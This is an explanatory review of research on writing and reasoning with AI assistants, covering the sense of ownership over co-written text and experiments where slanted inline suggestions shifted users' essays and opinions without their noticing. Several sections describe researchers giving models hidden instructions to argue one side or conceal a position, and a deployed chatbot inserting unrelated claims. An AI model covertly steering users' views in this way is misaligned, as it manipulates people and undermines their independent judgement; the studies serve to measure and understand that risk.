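# Reasoning and Writing with AI: The Sense That the Conclusions Are One's Own

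## What are co-authored reasoning and the sense of ownership?

Co-authored reasoning is thinking to which a person and a language model both contribute. The person brings a question or the start of a text, the model supplies some of the sentences, arguments or options, and the person reaches a conclusion that they usually regard as their own. People reason this way when they write letters and essays, choose between job offers, or analyse data at work. The sense of ownership is the feeling that the resulting text, idea or decision is "mine". Well before people wrote with chatbots, researchers who study organisations called this feeling psychological ownership and distinguished it from legal ownership.

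A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. According to *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), the core of this training is learning to predict which token, meaning a word or piece of a word, probably comes next. To produce a paragraph, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The output still depends on what the person has typed. After "The council should close the street because", the likely continuation is a reason, so the model will supply one whether or not the writer had one in mind.

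### How a model takes part

The smallest AI contribution is the inline suggestion, a short piece of text proposed at the cursor. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built an editor in which the writer clicks a button and one sentence appears in grey. Pressing Tab accepts the sentence up to the next punctuation mark and turns the accepted words black, like the rest of the draft. A writer who doesn't want the suggestion keeps typing. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) used a version in which Tab brings up to five alternatives, and a separate box takes instructions such as "use positive language".

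A model can also write the whole draft. Draxler and colleagues had people produce postcards from New York in four ways: writing the card themselves, editing up to 30 words of a generated one, choosing among three generated ones, or simply receiving one. In rewriting, the person writes first and the model works on the result. The order may matter a good deal, though the evidence here is only a hint from the remarks of three participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a writing tool for online mental health support. One felt most secure about ownership after drafting a reply alone and then having the tool strengthen it. The other two started from the tool's text and felt they were cleaning up after it.

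In a conversation with a chatbot, there may be no text to accept. Someone states a view, gets an objection, answers it, and leaves with the view changed or hardened. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which one respondent wrote that disagreeing with a flawed output "becomes part of my own thinking". Agents take over the most work. An agent is a language model with tools that works through many steps without waiting for approval, so a researcher can hand over a dataset and a question and get back a finished analysis. The agent will have decided which cases to drop and which comparison to run, choices that a researcher working alone would have had to make and perhaps defend.

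Help with wording is hard to separate from help with thinking. *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard division of writing into planning, putting ideas into sentences, and revising. According to *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), people who write mainly to convey content see the ideas and the planning as their main contribution. If an inline suggestion contains a new argument, the model has done some of the planning, even though the suggestion looks like help with putting ideas into sentences.

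### Three senses of "my conclusion"

Suppose a resident is writing to the council about a proposal to close her street to cars. She dislikes the traffic noise but hasn't made up her mind. She types two sentences about the noise and asks her AI assistant to continue. It adds that the shops would benefit because people on foot, unlike drivers, stop to look in windows. She likes this, builds the rest of the letter around it, and ends by asking the council to go ahead.

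Whether the conclusion is hers depends on what the question means. It could be about origin, or where the idea began. The complaint about noise began with her, but the argument about the shops, which took her from grumbling to a demand, did not. The question could also be about endorsement, or whether she accepts the conclusion after considering the reasons and would stand by them if a shopkeeper objected. Or it could be about felt ownership, her sense as she signs the letter that this is what she thinks.

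The answers can occur in almost any combination. She might talk to the shopkeepers the next day, decide that the argument holds, and still feel that the letter reads like a brochure. She then endorses a conclusion that didn't begin with her and doesn't feel like hers. Or she might be in a hurry and accept a sentence so close to her own way of talking that it feels hers at once, although she has never asked how many of the shops' customers arrive by car. She then has the feeling without the endorsement, which is awkward because she doesn't sense that anything is missing. If she asks the assistant to polish her own complaint, "I can't sleep with the window open", it may return a remark about residential amenity in which she no longer recognises herself.

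Owning a conclusion is also different from owning the reason for it. If she had wanted the street closed for years, the argument about the shops would be a borrowed reason for a view she already held. An opinion that came from someone else can still be one's own, since most people got most of their opinions that way. Philosophers have several competing accounts of what else is required.

People use the word "ownership" to mean different things. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 48 people who had just written a cover letter with suggestions from an AI assistant. Some said that they own a text when it contains their ideas, some when they have done the writing, and some when it has their voice. Seven put their contribution at roughly 75 to 85 percent. One of them explained that the experiences were their own but the assistant had formulated most of the words, which describes where the text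 came from more than how the writer felt about it.

Wei and colleagues asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. People said they could definitely have done the work without AI for 42 percent of the tasks that felt like their own and 63 percent of those that did not. Someone who had given up on children's books because they couldn't draw could feel strongly that a book illustrated with AI was theirs, because the vision was theirs. Others disowned work that they had merely approved. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". The sample was small (52 complete responses) and consisted largely of heavy AI users from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages are weak evidence about the public. The responses still show that people can feel they own work they didn't entirely produce and can approve work without feeling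 that it is theirs.

A signature doesn't reliably show who wrote a text or whether the signer feels they own it. Draxler and colleagues found that people who did not feel they owned an AI-generated postcard still often left the AI out when naming the author.

### How researchers measure the feeling

Researchers measure the sense of ownership by asking people about it, usually right after the task. Zhang and colleagues asked their writers four questions, each answered on a 7-point scale. The first was "How much ownership do you feel over the content of your writing?", and the other three were about responsibility for the text, personal connection to it, and emotional connection to it. They averaged the four answers to get an ownership score.

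Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, had already used the same four topics. They asked 31 people to produce short stories of 150 to 200 words, either alone or by writing a prompt for a model. The average ownership score was 6.29 for stories people wrote themselves and 1.80 with a three-word prompt. It was 3.90 with prompts of 50 to 100 words and 4.57 with prompts about as long as the story itself. People therefore felt noticeably less ownership of stories the model had rewritten, even when they had supplied a story's worth of words.

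Averaging four answers makes sense only if they rise and fall together. Researchers check this with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement between the items. Joshi and Vogel got 0.96, and in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2026) they got 0.94 with answers on a scale from 0 to 100. A high alpha shows that the items consistently measure one thing, but that may not be what the researcher meant to measure.

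The wording of questions about ownership varies a lot from study to study. Rismani and colleagues asked for agreement, on a 5-point scale, with statements such as "I feel like I am the author of the cover letter", but also with "I am the main contributor to the content of the cover letter", which is closer to a claim about origin. The alpha for their items was 0.71. Draxler and colleagues asked "To whom should this text belong", with a slider running from "me" to "AI". Because of the word "should", answers may reflect a judgement about fairness as much as a feeling. They noted that no established method for measuring ownership existed at the time. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) uses a more fine-grained questionnaire, in which users of creative AI rate separately whether it diminished, preserved or augmented their ownership of the idea, the style, the process and the final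 result. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) separates ownership from the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions. Scores from different questionnaires are therefore not interchangeable, even when researchers report them under the same name.

Another gap is that nearly all these items are about a text. The resident could rate her letter 3 out of 7 and still be entirely sure that the opinion in it is hers, and a question about "the content of your writing" would not reveal that.

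### Reading the numbers

Research on influence instead measures whether people's opinions moved. Nobody can rerun the resident's evening without the assistant, so experimenters compare groups. They might recruit several hundred people and randomly assign each to write either with an assistant that favours closing the street or without one, as part of the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in what they thought about cars beforehand. If the average opinions differ afterwards, the cause is either the assistant or chance, and chance matters less as the groups get larger. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so big. The difference between the group averages is the attitude shift. It is a group measure, so it can't show which individuals would have thought something else without the assistant.

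Zhang and colleagues randomly split 176 participants into two groups. Everyone wrote an email without AI help and a cover letter with AI suggestions. For one group, the model matched its suggestions to a sample of the person's earlier writing. The two groups' ownership scores were similar for the email, averaging about 5.6 and 5.7. For the cover letter, scores averaged about 4.35 with ordinary suggestions and about 5.2 with style-matched ones. This difference is good evidence about the effect of style matching. The drop from the email to the cover letter is weaker evidence about the effect of AI help, because the kind of document also changed and people may feel less attached to cover letters.

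Whether a gap of almost 0.9 points is large depends on how much people's scores differ anyway, which the standard deviation measures. The standard deviation of the cover letter scores was about 1.6 points, so the gap is a little over half a standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a reader compare results from 5-point, 7-point and 100-point scales, and researchers often label the result *d*. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations puts the average person in one group above 58 percent of the other group, a shift of 0.5 above 69 percent, and a shift of 0.8 above 79 percent. Rismani and colleagues, for instance, found that people who had watched a video on how their assistant works handed in letters with more language errors than people who had only learned how to use it, with a *d* of 0.67. An average difference of half a standard deviation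 doesn't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a long way.

In Zhang and colleagues' randomised experiment, accepted AI suggestions made up close to 30 percent of the assisted drafts. Matching the suggestions to the writer's style raised that share by about five percentage points, and it also raised the writer's sense of ownership. This is another case where how much a text felt like the writer's own did not match how much of it the writer had produced.

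Odds are less intuitive. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of a handbook for reviewers of health research, Higgins, Li and Deeks list the odds ratio among the standard measures for outcomes with two possible values, such as asking for the closure or not. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 50 of 100 residents ask for the closure, the odds are 1; if 75 do, the odds are 3. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so a ratio of 2 means that the odds doubled, not that twice as many people asked. Doubling the odds raises 10 percent to 18 percent, 50 percent to 67 percent, and 90 percent to only about 95 percent.

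## Does writing with an opinionated assistant change people's views?

Researchers had evidence that suggested text affects what people write before today's chatbots existed. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) had 38 people review restaurants they knew, using a phone keyboard that offered whole phrases as shortcuts. The phrases leaned positive for half of each person's reviews and more negative for the other half. The positive phrases increased the praise in the reviews by about 77 percent as much as an extra star from the reviewer would have. It was less clear whether the phrases changed anyone's opinion. The reviewers rated each restaurant before and after writing, and the ratings rose by 0.27 stars with the positive phrases and by 0.1 with the negative ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. With only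 38 people, the experiment could have missed a small change of opinion.

### The social media experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran a much larger experiment and measured opinions as well as text. They recruited 1,506 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and had them write a reply of at least five sentences to a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone as the control group, another third had an assistant that argued for social media, and the rest had one that argued against it. Both assistants used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and suggested text inline that the writer could accept one word at a time.

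The researchers biased GPT-3 without retraining it. Their software put a hidden instruction before the writer's text, asking the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This instruction alone was too weak, because GPT-3 would switch sides if the writer argued firmly for the opposite view. So the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence on why social media is good (or bad). With a similar instruction, the resident writing to her council could have complained that the closure would ruin the shops and still received a sentence about how they would benefit. Judges rated a sample of the suggestions and found that 86 percent of the complete sentences took the intended side, compared with 62 percent of the suggestions that continued a sentence the writer had already begun.

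Participants' posts shifted towards the assistant's slant. In the control group, participants argued that social media is good for society in 28 percent of their sentences and that it is bad in 38 percent. The favourable assistant doubled the odds of a favourable sentence, which would raise the favourable share from 28 percent to about 44 percent. The critical assistant doubled the odds of a critical sentence, which would raise the critical share from 38 percent to about 55 percent.

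Letting the assistant do the writing doesn't seem to fully explain its influence on people's posts. On average, people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, wrote another 25 percent jointly with the model, and took only 11.5 percent whole. One in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten had the model write more than three quarters of the post. Haste also made a difference, since posts finished in under 160 seconds leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences, still wrote posts that differed from the control group's by about a third of a standard deviation.

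The assistants changed people's opinions less than they changed the text. In a survey after the task, 35 percent of the control group said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had written with the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations (*d* = 0.22), and the critical one shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small by the usual standards, but a difference of ten percentage points is large for a task that took about six minutes. Because the two assistants shifted opinion in opposite directions, the cause can't simply be that writing with AI makes people feel better or worse about technology.

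Jakesch and colleagues call it *latent persuasion* when a model that produces some views more often than others changes its users' opinions without anyone openly trying to persuade them. They compare it to a default option on a form, which influences people by making one choice easier, as the assistant does by making one opinion easier to express. Nobody has to plan this, because a model can come to favour some views by accident. A sceptical reader also has no single message to examine, because the influence comes from which arguments keep turning up, and each of them may be sensible.

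That may be why so few people noticed. Among writers whose view matched the assistant's, 10 percent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30 percent said this, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced. The assistant had inspired or changed their argument, according to 34 percent of the writers who agreed with it and about 20 percent of those who disagreed.

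The researchers asked participants about their earlier opinions only after the task, because stating a view beforehand might have made them reluctant to change it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, but their recollections differed by 14 percent of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used. The most likely explanation is that some people who had changed their minds remembered having held the new view all along. They would have no reason to think the assistant had influenced them, because they wouldn't know their view had changed.

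The figures on noticing are also less precise than they look, because the researchers used people's recalled opinions to sort them into those who agreed with the assistant and those who didn't. Someone the assistant had persuaded could therefore count as having agreed from the start.

### More issues, and opinions recorded in advance

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, a second team that included Jakesch, dealt with the memory problem by recording opinions weeks before participants wrote. Their paper, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It covers two online experiments with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

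The first experiment did not include the early measurement. Its 1,485 participants wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others had inline suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. In a later survey, the people with suggestions were almost half a point more in favour of testing than those who wrote alone. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the scale as running from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", so the difference was almost an eighth of its range. On average, the assistant made people somewhat more favourable towards testing, but few can have gone from firm opposition to firm support.

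A third group read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before they started writing. The list had a smaller effect than the suggestions, so it seems to matter that people meet the arguments while writing their own sentences. Attention may explain the difference, since people can skim a list but have to deal with text that keeps appearing at the cursor. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller explanation based on how people compose when suggestions keep arriving.

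About 30 percent of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted as well. People choose whether to accept suggestions, so this group isn't a random sample and could differ from the control group in other ways. Most obviously, they were probably more sceptical of testing, the essay's topic, to begin with, since people in the social media experiment who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. They still ended up closer to the assistant's position, which makes the finding harder to dismiss. Counting accepted words is therefore a poor way to find out whom an assistant has influenced.

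The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Each of its 1,097 participants wrote about one of these, and GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People's views moved towards the assistant's side from what they had said weeks earlier, while the control group's views didn't move. Jakesch and colleagues had picked social media for their own study because opinions on it were mixed and not too entrenched, and they had raised this as a doubt about their results. Many people already have a view on the death penalty, so the second experiment partly answers that doubt.

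Awareness was as low as before. Science News reports that about three quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither made the shift smaller. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, since similar measures have had some success against misinformation.

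Perhaps the warning's failure shouldn't be so surprising. Science News likens the warning to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. A notice like that leaves people to work out which suggestions to distrust, and in which direction, which is difficult when every suggestion sounds reasonable. The later disclosure's failure is harder to explain this way. By then people knew that the assistant had been biased and could have discounted what it had told them, but on average they kept the opinion. The experiment tested only these two kinds of notice, so a warning next to each slanted suggestion might do better.

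### Were people pleasing the researchers?

An experimenter demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. People who spend five minutes with software that keeps praising social media, and then get a question about social media, might guess what the study is testing. Arnold and colleagues thought this was the most serious threat to their result. They called the suggested phrases "shortcuts" so that participants would think about speed and wouldn't take the phrases as a hint about what to write.

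Jakesch's team avoided asking the main opinion question right after the writing task, and asked people what they thought the study was about. Only about 14 percent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Williams-Ceci's team hid the key question among others on unrelated subjects. Such precautions make the study's purpose harder to guess, but they don't show how much guessing it would affect the results.

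Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether people change their answers to support the researchers' hypothesis. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. On average, the results stayed the same. Even when the researchers paid people to confirm the hypothesis, the results changed only in some cases. Most people who fill in online surveys seem either unable to work out how to help the researchers or uninterested in doing so.

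*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) tested how far participants' answers could be distorted by knowing what the researchers wanted. It deliberately signalled this to participants in 11 standard tasks, and the resulting limits on the distortion averaged 0.13 standard deviations. That is modest, but the shift in the social media experiment was also modest, at 0.2. If everyone in that experiment had known the hypothesis and wanted to help, demand of this size could account for more than half of the effect. Only one in seven came near the hypothesis when asked, so the real contribution was probably much smaller. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), also concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

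The failed warnings are also relevant here, because telling people that the assistant is biased gives them a strong clue about the study's purpose. That clue should have enlarged the shift if people wanted to please the researchers, and reduced it if they disliked being manipulated. The two reactions might have cancelled out, but a simpler explanation is that most people were reporting what they thought.

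### Paid participants

People who write for a dollar or two have reason to finish quickly and may not care much about the essay. Writing times suggest that haste made the effect on the text larger but did not create it. Participants may also want to please whoever is paying them. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) put strong pressure on participants in a laboratory, on Prolific and on MTurk, another website for paid tasks. All three groups responded very little.

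An assistant's bias can also carry over into the writing of people who aren't working online for pay. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) studied 123 students from one undergraduate course in Dhaka, in a laboratory where they had no access to other AI tools. Each student wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduates' descriptions came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some with a neutral chatbot, and some with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to steer women and men towards stereotypical careers.

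The researchers counted sentences that portrayed the graduate as independent or driven by goals. Among students who wrote alone, the share of such sentences was 12 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women. The gap was 24 points with the biased chatbot and 3 points with the neutral one. Nearly all of the increase with the biased chatbot came from a lower share in essays about women. Each comparison rests on about 40 essays, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The study also measured only what students wrote, so it doesn't show that they came to think differently about women's careers. The main evidence on whether inline suggestions change opinions still comes from online experiments.

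### Would an ordinary assistant have such a lean?

GPT-3 argued for one side because researchers had told it to. Jakesch's team chose a strong lean to find out what was possible, and most assistants in use will be less one-sided. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much less. It combined thousands of real requests for writing help with 212 neutrally worded political issues, then classified the texts that eight models from late 2024 produced. Each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on 70 percent or more of the issues, though that stance was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, mostly took one side on 111 issues (52 percent). A few of these, such as domestic violence, are subjects on which hardly anyone would want balance, but most of the 212 issues are contested.

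So ordinary models do lean, though here a lean only meant that a majority of a model's texts favored one side, a looser standard than the 86 percent of suggestions in the social media experiment. The eight models also leaned the same way on most issues, so a writer who switched between them would usually have found the same slant, and people who compared results would have had little chance of noticing it.

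The first, weaker version of Jakesch's hidden instruction failed with people who argued firmly for the other side, because the model went along with them. An ordinary assistant has no second instruction to hold it to a position, so it will probably tend to reinforce the views of writers who have already taken a side. Its own lean should most affect someone like the resident, who has typed two sentences about noise and hasn't decided what she wants.

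Companies can also slant their assistants deliberately. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite this episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* as a reason to study covert steering. The claims were easy to notice because they had nothing to do with the conversations. The writing experiments suggest that people would be much slower to notice a slant that stayed on topic.

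The control groups in both writing experiments wrote without AI, so neither experiment compared a leaning assistant with a balanced one. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) made that comparison for chatbots, giving some people a liberal or conservative chatbot and others a neutral one. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats moved towards whichever side their chatbot took, and Republicans given the liberal chatbot moved towards its side. Republicans given the conservative chatbot showed no clear change, perhaps because they already agreed with it. The chatbots' lean therefore affected people's views beyond any effect of discussing politics with an AI.

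### Does the change last beyond the session?

Both writing experiments asked people for their opinions soon after they had finished writing. Their views might have seemed changed only because one set of arguments was fresh in mind, and might have returned to normal by the next morning. Williams-Ceci's team also recorded opinions weeks in advance, which shows where people started but not how long any change lasted.

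The best available evidence comes from a pilot, also about social media, that Velez and colleagues ran in July 2026 before their eight-week field experiment. They randomly assigned users of their own chatbot platform to a chatbot with one of two hidden instructions. One instruction was to argue that social media benefits mental health without revealing that it had a position, and the other was to be balanced. The researchers then paid people to discuss the subject with the chatbot. While the instructions were active, the one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the effects Jakesch's team found. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

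The longest-lasting effect was on whether people believed that scientists agree social media is harmful. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had talked to the one-sided chatbot were still less inclined to say that scientists agree on this, by about 0.1 standard deviations.

A shift that lasts three weeks is more than the immediate effect of hearing an argument, and it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But these people had a conversation about social media, which probably takes more thought than accepting or ignoring an inline suggestion. Opinions changed by inline suggestions could fade sooner. They could also last longer if the writer later defends the essay in public, as the resident would if the council invited her to speak.

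## How does a suggested idea enter a writer's own argument?

Asking people for their views after they write an essay can show that their opinion changed, but little about how. To study how, Bhat and colleagues had 19 people in the United States and Britain write about social media with an assistant that leaned one way or the other, then interviewed each of them by video call straight afterwards. The interviewer replayed the session, paused where a suggestion had appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking. The researchers also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the earlier social media experiment.

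In standard theories of writing, the writer thinks about the topic, remembers something relevant, puts it into words and checks the result. Bhat and colleagues use the term *reactive writing* for when the thinking starts from a suggestion instead. The writer then asks "Do I agree with this suggestion?" rather than "What do I think about this?"

### From suggestion to paragraph

The suggestions appeared after the writer had stopped typing for about two seconds. People often stop typing to work out what to say next, so a suggestion tends to arrive while a thought is half formed. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence", and started typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Bhat and colleagues call this step attention capture.

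Next, the writer decides whether to keep the suggested sentence. Most participants kept sentences they broadly agreed with, and some kept any that didn't contradict what they had meant to say. Several pointed out that judging a sentence takes less effort than composing one. One participant had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media, but used suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". That is a reasonable test of whether a sentence is true, but a poor way to decide whether it belongs in this person's essay, since many other sentences would also pass. Two participants read the suggestions carefully at first but later began accepting them before reading to the end.

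After accepting a suggested sentence, the writer makes it personal. One participant accepted "overall, social media is good for society", deleted "overall" because they weren't sure that the good outweighed the bad, and went on to describe their own experience. "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it", they explained. The participant accepted the claim first and found a reason for it afterwards. Most edits similarly changed the wording or added an example but kept the main idea.

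The resident writing to her council about closing her street might do the same. She keeps the sentence about the shops, changes "pedestrians" to "people on foot", and adds that she discovered the bakery on the corner only because she was walking past. That memory is real and her own, but it also makes the paragraph sound so much like her that she has little reason to wonder where the argument came from.

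Writers who rejected a suggestion didn't always return to their own plan. Two participants disliked what the assistant had proposed and wrote rebuttals, so they were still writing about a subject it had introduced.

Participants felt in full control because they could refuse or delete anything. One said the assistant hadn't influenced them, "Because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." Another noticed that they had drifted from a neutral position but didn't mind, since they could always have gone back to it. But participants had no say in which sentences the assistant suggested. Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, a theory about the news media. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press may fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling people what to think about". If the assistant never mentions that closing one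 street sends its traffic down the next, the resident can't weigh that point, however carefully she judges the sentences she does see.

The interviews covered only nineteen people, three of whom mostly found the assistant an intrusion. The method may also exaggerate the role of the suggestions. The replay highlighted accepted text, and the interview guide included a question about where the idea for a sentence had come from, with "previous sentence, suggestion?" noted as possible answers, so people who didn't know would have had a plausible answer in front of them.

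### What the logs add

In the logs, people who wrote with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, in roughly 250 seconds rather than 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated that the control group's pauses would have kept suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds, so people with an assistant paused at least 37 seconds longer with a suggestion on screen. They seem to have used much of the time they saved on typing to read and judge suggestions.

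The researchers then used language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. In sessions with the critical assistant, "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6 percent of the suggestions, 14.5 percent of the finished essays, and about 7.5 percent of the text that people had typed themselves. Across all topics, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that it appeared in the essay by 3.97, and the odds that it appeared in the text people typed themselves by 1.65. For a topic that would otherwise appear a fifth of the time, those ratios would raise the share to about 50 percent and 29 percent, respectively.

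The larger ratio is partly trivial, because accepting a sentence about loneliness puts loneliness in the essay. The smaller ratio is more interesting, but it is a correlation, because the study did not randomly assign who would see a suggestion about loneliness. The assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone who had already started on loneliness was more likely to get a suggestion about it. Some topics are also so obvious that they would appear in both the suggestions and the essays anyway. People who write for longer also pause more often, see more suggestions and cover more topics. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

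A different comparison in the same logs is more reliable because people were assigned an assistant at random. Those with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Essays written with either assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than the control group's. So the assistants did change what people wrote about, but it is still unclear how much of the 1.65 comes from suggestions changing what people typed themselves.

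Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, came closer to isolating this by assigning the assistant's topics at random. They asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a home-stay website. The researchers had trained three versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to favour hobbies, work or hospitality, and each person's assistant ran on one of them. People whose assistant favoured hobbies wrote an average of 20 words about them, compared with 10 and 7 words in the other two groups. An assistant that favoured work raised the number of words about work from about 6 to 14. The differences for hospitality were proportionally smaller, probably because people introducing themselves to guests write about hospitality anyway.

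Poddar and colleagues still found extra words about hobbies and work after adjusting for how many suggested words each person had accepted. This supports the idea that people take up topics from suggestions they read but don't accept. It isn't conclusive, because people weren't randomly assigned how much to accept. The two researchers who sorted the sentences by topic also knew which assistant each writer had used, which could have affected how they classified ambiguous sentences.

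The form of the suggestion probably matters. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw AI suggestions wrote answers that resembled the suggestions in wording, structure and attitude to particular points. The resemblance was strongest when the suggestion was a complete answer rather than an outline. A complete answer supplies the content that an outline leaves the writer to find, so the writer has little to do except agree or disagree.

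### Why would opinions follow?

People can write about addiction without thinking that social media is bad, so the change of topic doesn't explain why their opinions also changed. Researchers have several possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that people learned something. The resident may never have thought about the shops, and if the point is a good one, it should count with her. If this explanation is right, unfamiliar arguments should move people more than familiar ones, and it shouldn't matter much whether people write or just read. Research outside co-writing offers decent support for this. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between how much people said they had learned from a conversation with an AI and how far their attitudes changed. The accompanying significance figures imply only about eight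 data points, presumably one for each persuasion strategy, so the correlation is little evidence about individuals. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who saw a slanted AI summary above or among their search results moved towards its position, even though they wrote nothing. But in the experiment on standardised testing that Dolan describes, the same arguments had less effect as a fixed list than as suggestions, so new information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

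People may also have adopted the assistant's view out of deference, because they took it for an expert. In Jakesch and colleagues' social media experiment, 84 percent of those whose opinion the assistant shared called it knowledgeable, and only 15 percent of those it contradicted said that it wasn't. One of Bhat's interviewees inferred from the vocabulary that the text was written by someone who had researched the subject. If deference is the cause, the same sentences should have less effect when people believe that they come from a crude phone keyboard. Warning people that the assistant is biased should also weaken the effect, but in the later experiments it didn't. The ratings of expertise are hard to interpret because people gave them after writing and may have rated the assistant highly because it agreed with them.

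Jakesch and colleagues compared the assistant's influence to the pull of a default, which could explain a good deal of the text. An inline suggestion isn't quite a default, since it disappears if the writer keeps typing, but some of Bhat's participants treated it as one. One said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." If suggestions work like defaults, people should absorb more of the assistant's slant when they are in a hurry, as they did in the social media experiment, and less if accepting a sentence takes more work than pressing a key. But a default explains only how a sentence got into the essay. Someone can leave a box ticked on a form without believing what it says, so something else has to connect the text to the writer's opinion.

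### Inferring a view, or arguing oneself into it

Self-perception theory offers one such connection. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often work out their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, by looking at what they did and under what circumstances. His test built on a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith, who had students do a very dull task and then paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next person that it was fun. The students who got one dollar later rated the task more highly. Festinger and Carlsmith thought that these students had felt uncomfortable about lying for so little and had changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort. Bem described the situation to people who hadn't taken part and asked them what the student really thought. They also guessed that the student who got one dollar had liked the task more. Since onlookers feel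 none of the liar's discomfort, Bem argued that the students could have reached their opinion as the onlookers did, by inferring that anyone who praised the task for only one dollar must have quite liked it.

In co-writing, this would mean that the resident rereads her letter, sees that she has asked for the closure, and concludes that she must be in favour. Jakesch and colleagues note that this should mainly affect people without a settled view. The effect should also be weaker when the writer sees an outside reason for the words, as the students paid twenty dollars did. A warning about the assistant's bias provides such a reason, so it should have reduced the shift. Perhaps it didn't because the writers had chosen to keep each sentence and so still counted it as their own statement.

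Self-persuasion is a different process, in which people are persuaded by reasons they come up with themselves. The resident looks for support for the claim about the shops, remembers the bakery, and finds her own example convincing. If this is what happens, the third step of reactive writing is the important one, and people who elaborate on a suggestion should change their minds more than people who accept it and move on.

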